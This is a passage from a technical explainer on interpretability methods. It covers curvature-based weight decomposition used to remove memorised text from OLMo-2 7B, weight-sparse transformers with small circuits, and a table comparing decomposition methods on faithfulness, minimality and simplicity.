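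Curvature measures how sharply the loss bends upwards when we move the weights in some direction. If a direction is flat, the weights can move along it without raising the loss much. A full description of a matrix's curvature needs a number for every pair of weights, which would be about 5.6 trillion numbers for an MLP matrix in VPD's target model.

K-FAC, one of the measures in Mayner's clustering experiment, approximates them using two much smaller tables. One records which directions are strong in the matrix's input activations, and the other which directions in its output the loss is sensitive to. For the same MLP matrix, the two tables contain about 10 million numbers in total. Under this approximation, a rank-one piece has high curvature if its read direction is often active and the loss often depends on its write direction.

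The main directions of the two tables also provide a way to split the matrix. Let $v_j$ be the main directions of the incoming activations and $u_i$ those of the gradients at the output. Then

$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\,u_i v_j^\top, \qquad C_{ij} = u_i^\top W v_j,$$

and the estimated curvature of each piece is $\lambda_i\mu_j$, where $\lambda_i$ and $\mu_j$ measure the strength of the two directions. There are as many pieces as the matrix has weights, which is far more than SVD gives. But the write directions are still perpendicular. In the six-weight network, at most one of the three columns could be a single piece, since no two columns are at right angles.

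Earlier studies linked memorised examples to high curvature, because a model that has stored one exact answer is easily disturbed. But when curvature is averaged over a dataset, the directions used for memorisation have lower curvature than shared directions. Suppose 1,000 memorised passages each have a curvature of 100 along their own direction and zero along the other passages' directions. Each of these directions then has an average curvature of 0.1. A shared direction with a curvature of 1 on every passage averages 1, so it ranks above all of them.

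To test this, Merullo and colleagues removed low-curvature pieces from two of the MLP matrices in each of three layers of OLMo-2 7B, a language model with public training data. They kept the highest-curvature pieces that together made up 60% of the total curvature. They gave the model the first 64 tokens of passages it had memorised and checked whether it continued with exactly the next 48. They also tested it on famous historical quotations. They compared their method with SVD, with the smallest parts removed, and with BalancedSubnet, which trains on examples of the text to be forgotten. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

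| | Recites training text | Recites quotations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| Curvature | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| SVD | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |

The curvature edit worked well, but SVD did nearly as well here without using any data. Curvature had a clearer advantage in the one-billion-parameter version, where the model recited 27.7% of the quotations after the curvature edit and 39.6% after the SVD edit. An image classifier that had memorised wrong labels gave the true label for 66.5% of the mislabelled training images after the curvature edit, compared with 58.9% after the SVD edit. The evidence that curvature is the right criterion therefore comes mainly from the smaller models. The two methods are also harder to compare in the 7B model because their best settings involved different layers.

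The effects on other skills are more interesting for understanding the model. Relative to its original scores, the edited 7B model kept:

| Kind of task | Performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text provided | 93–99% |
| Questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic-heavy maths | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

In a word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same reasoning as before but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. The edit also reduced recall of rare facts more than of common ones. Accuracy on naming a company's chief executive fell by 78% relative to the original model, while accuracy on naming a country's largest city hardly changed.

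Merullo and colleagues leave open whether the model memorises its arithmetic. A low-curvature direction is one that few inputs depend on strongly, and it could hold either a precise algorithm for addition or a list of memorised sums. Finding out which would require looking at individual pieces, whereas this analysis deals with broad bands of them.

Curvature-based splitting meets parameter faithfulness and simplicity, because the pieces add up exactly to the original weights and each has rank one. It doesn't look for a small set of pieces for each input. The edit also tests only a few fixed removals, so it doesn't establish mechanistic faithfulness. The method ranks pieces by curvature alone, but a direct estimate of the harm from removing a piece would also depend on the size of $C_{ij}$. This may not matter much for separating general skills from recitation.

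### Training with few weights

Researchers at OpenAI changed the network instead of looking for a better way to split it. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest entries of each matrix, lowering the number kept during the first part of training. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

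They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or double quote. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it well, fixing everything outside the circuit at its average activation. The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense model with the same loss on the training data. Removing only the circuit severely damaged the sparse model's performance on the task.

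The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron in the first MLP layer detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double ones and negative for single ones. An attention head in a later layer uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string. The parts involved have a total of 41 connections to the rest of the model, so a researcher could plausibly have found this circuit without knowing the task in advance.

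Judging from its circuit for nested lists, the model seems to count open brackets by averaging a signal over all the preceding tokens. If so, a long list should dilute the signal. Two open brackets give an average of 0.2 over ten tokens, but only 0.05 over 40. Gao and colleagues found that the full model, including everything outside the circuit, does fail to close long nested lists correctly, as do dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence than an ablation alone, because the explanation predicted behaviour on inputs that weren't used to find it.

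Parameter faithfulness is automatic here because the parts are the weights themselves, and a single weight is about as simple as a part can be. But the circuits are minimal for a whole task rather than for each input. Fixing everything outside a circuit at once is a weaker test than VPD's adversary, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this test isn't a perfect measure of faithfulness. Some concepts are still spread over several neurons that also have other functions. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found that most of the nonzero weights in sparse models can't yet be explained individually.

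The main drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute for training and use as dense models of the same ability. Making a sparse model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both its ability and its interpretability, but Gao and colleagues had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

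Decomposing an ordinary model leaves its capability intact, and most of the compute is spent only once. In VPD's main run, the importance network alone took about twice the compute of the original training, judging by its size and the number of tokens. The explanations don't capture all of the model's performance, since keeping only the important subcomponents reduces it about as much as cutting training compute by a factor of eight. That factor is much smaller than 100 to 1,000, although the two figures measure different things.

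Decomposition seems the better choice for understanding a model already in use, while sparse training seems more suitable for studying what complete circuits look like. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also think researchers could use sparse models to develop tools for interpreting weights, and that these tools could later work on dense models if researchers find the right directions in parameter space.

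Gao and colleagues tried to connect sparse and dense models by training a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate its activations into those of an existing dense model and back. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to choose a single quotation mark. A similar edit for a different task had a weaker effect. The experiments covered only these two tasks in a small model. This approach also faces the same objection as transcoders, because the sparse model has its own weights and may compute the same outputs in a different way from the dense model.

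### The methods side by side

In this table, "trained" means that a method's loss rewards a property without guaranteeing it.

| Method | Basis for choosing parts | Parameter faithfulness | Minimality | Simplicity | Mechanistic faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVD | Size within the matrix | Exact | No | Rank one | No |
| L3D | Gradients on single examples | No | Trained, for gradients only | Low rank | No |
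| Curvature | Average effect on the loss | Exact | No | Rank one | No |
| Weight-sparse training | Few nonzero weights | Automatic | Per task, after pruning | Single weights | Partial test, one removal per circuit |
| APD | Gradient attributions and output | Trained | Trained, with a preset average | Penalty on rank | Partial test, after training |
| SPD | Random ablations | Trained | Trained | Rank one | Trained, for typical ablations |
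| VPD | Random and worst-case ablations | Exact, with the remainder | Trained | Rank one | Trained, but fails under long attacks |
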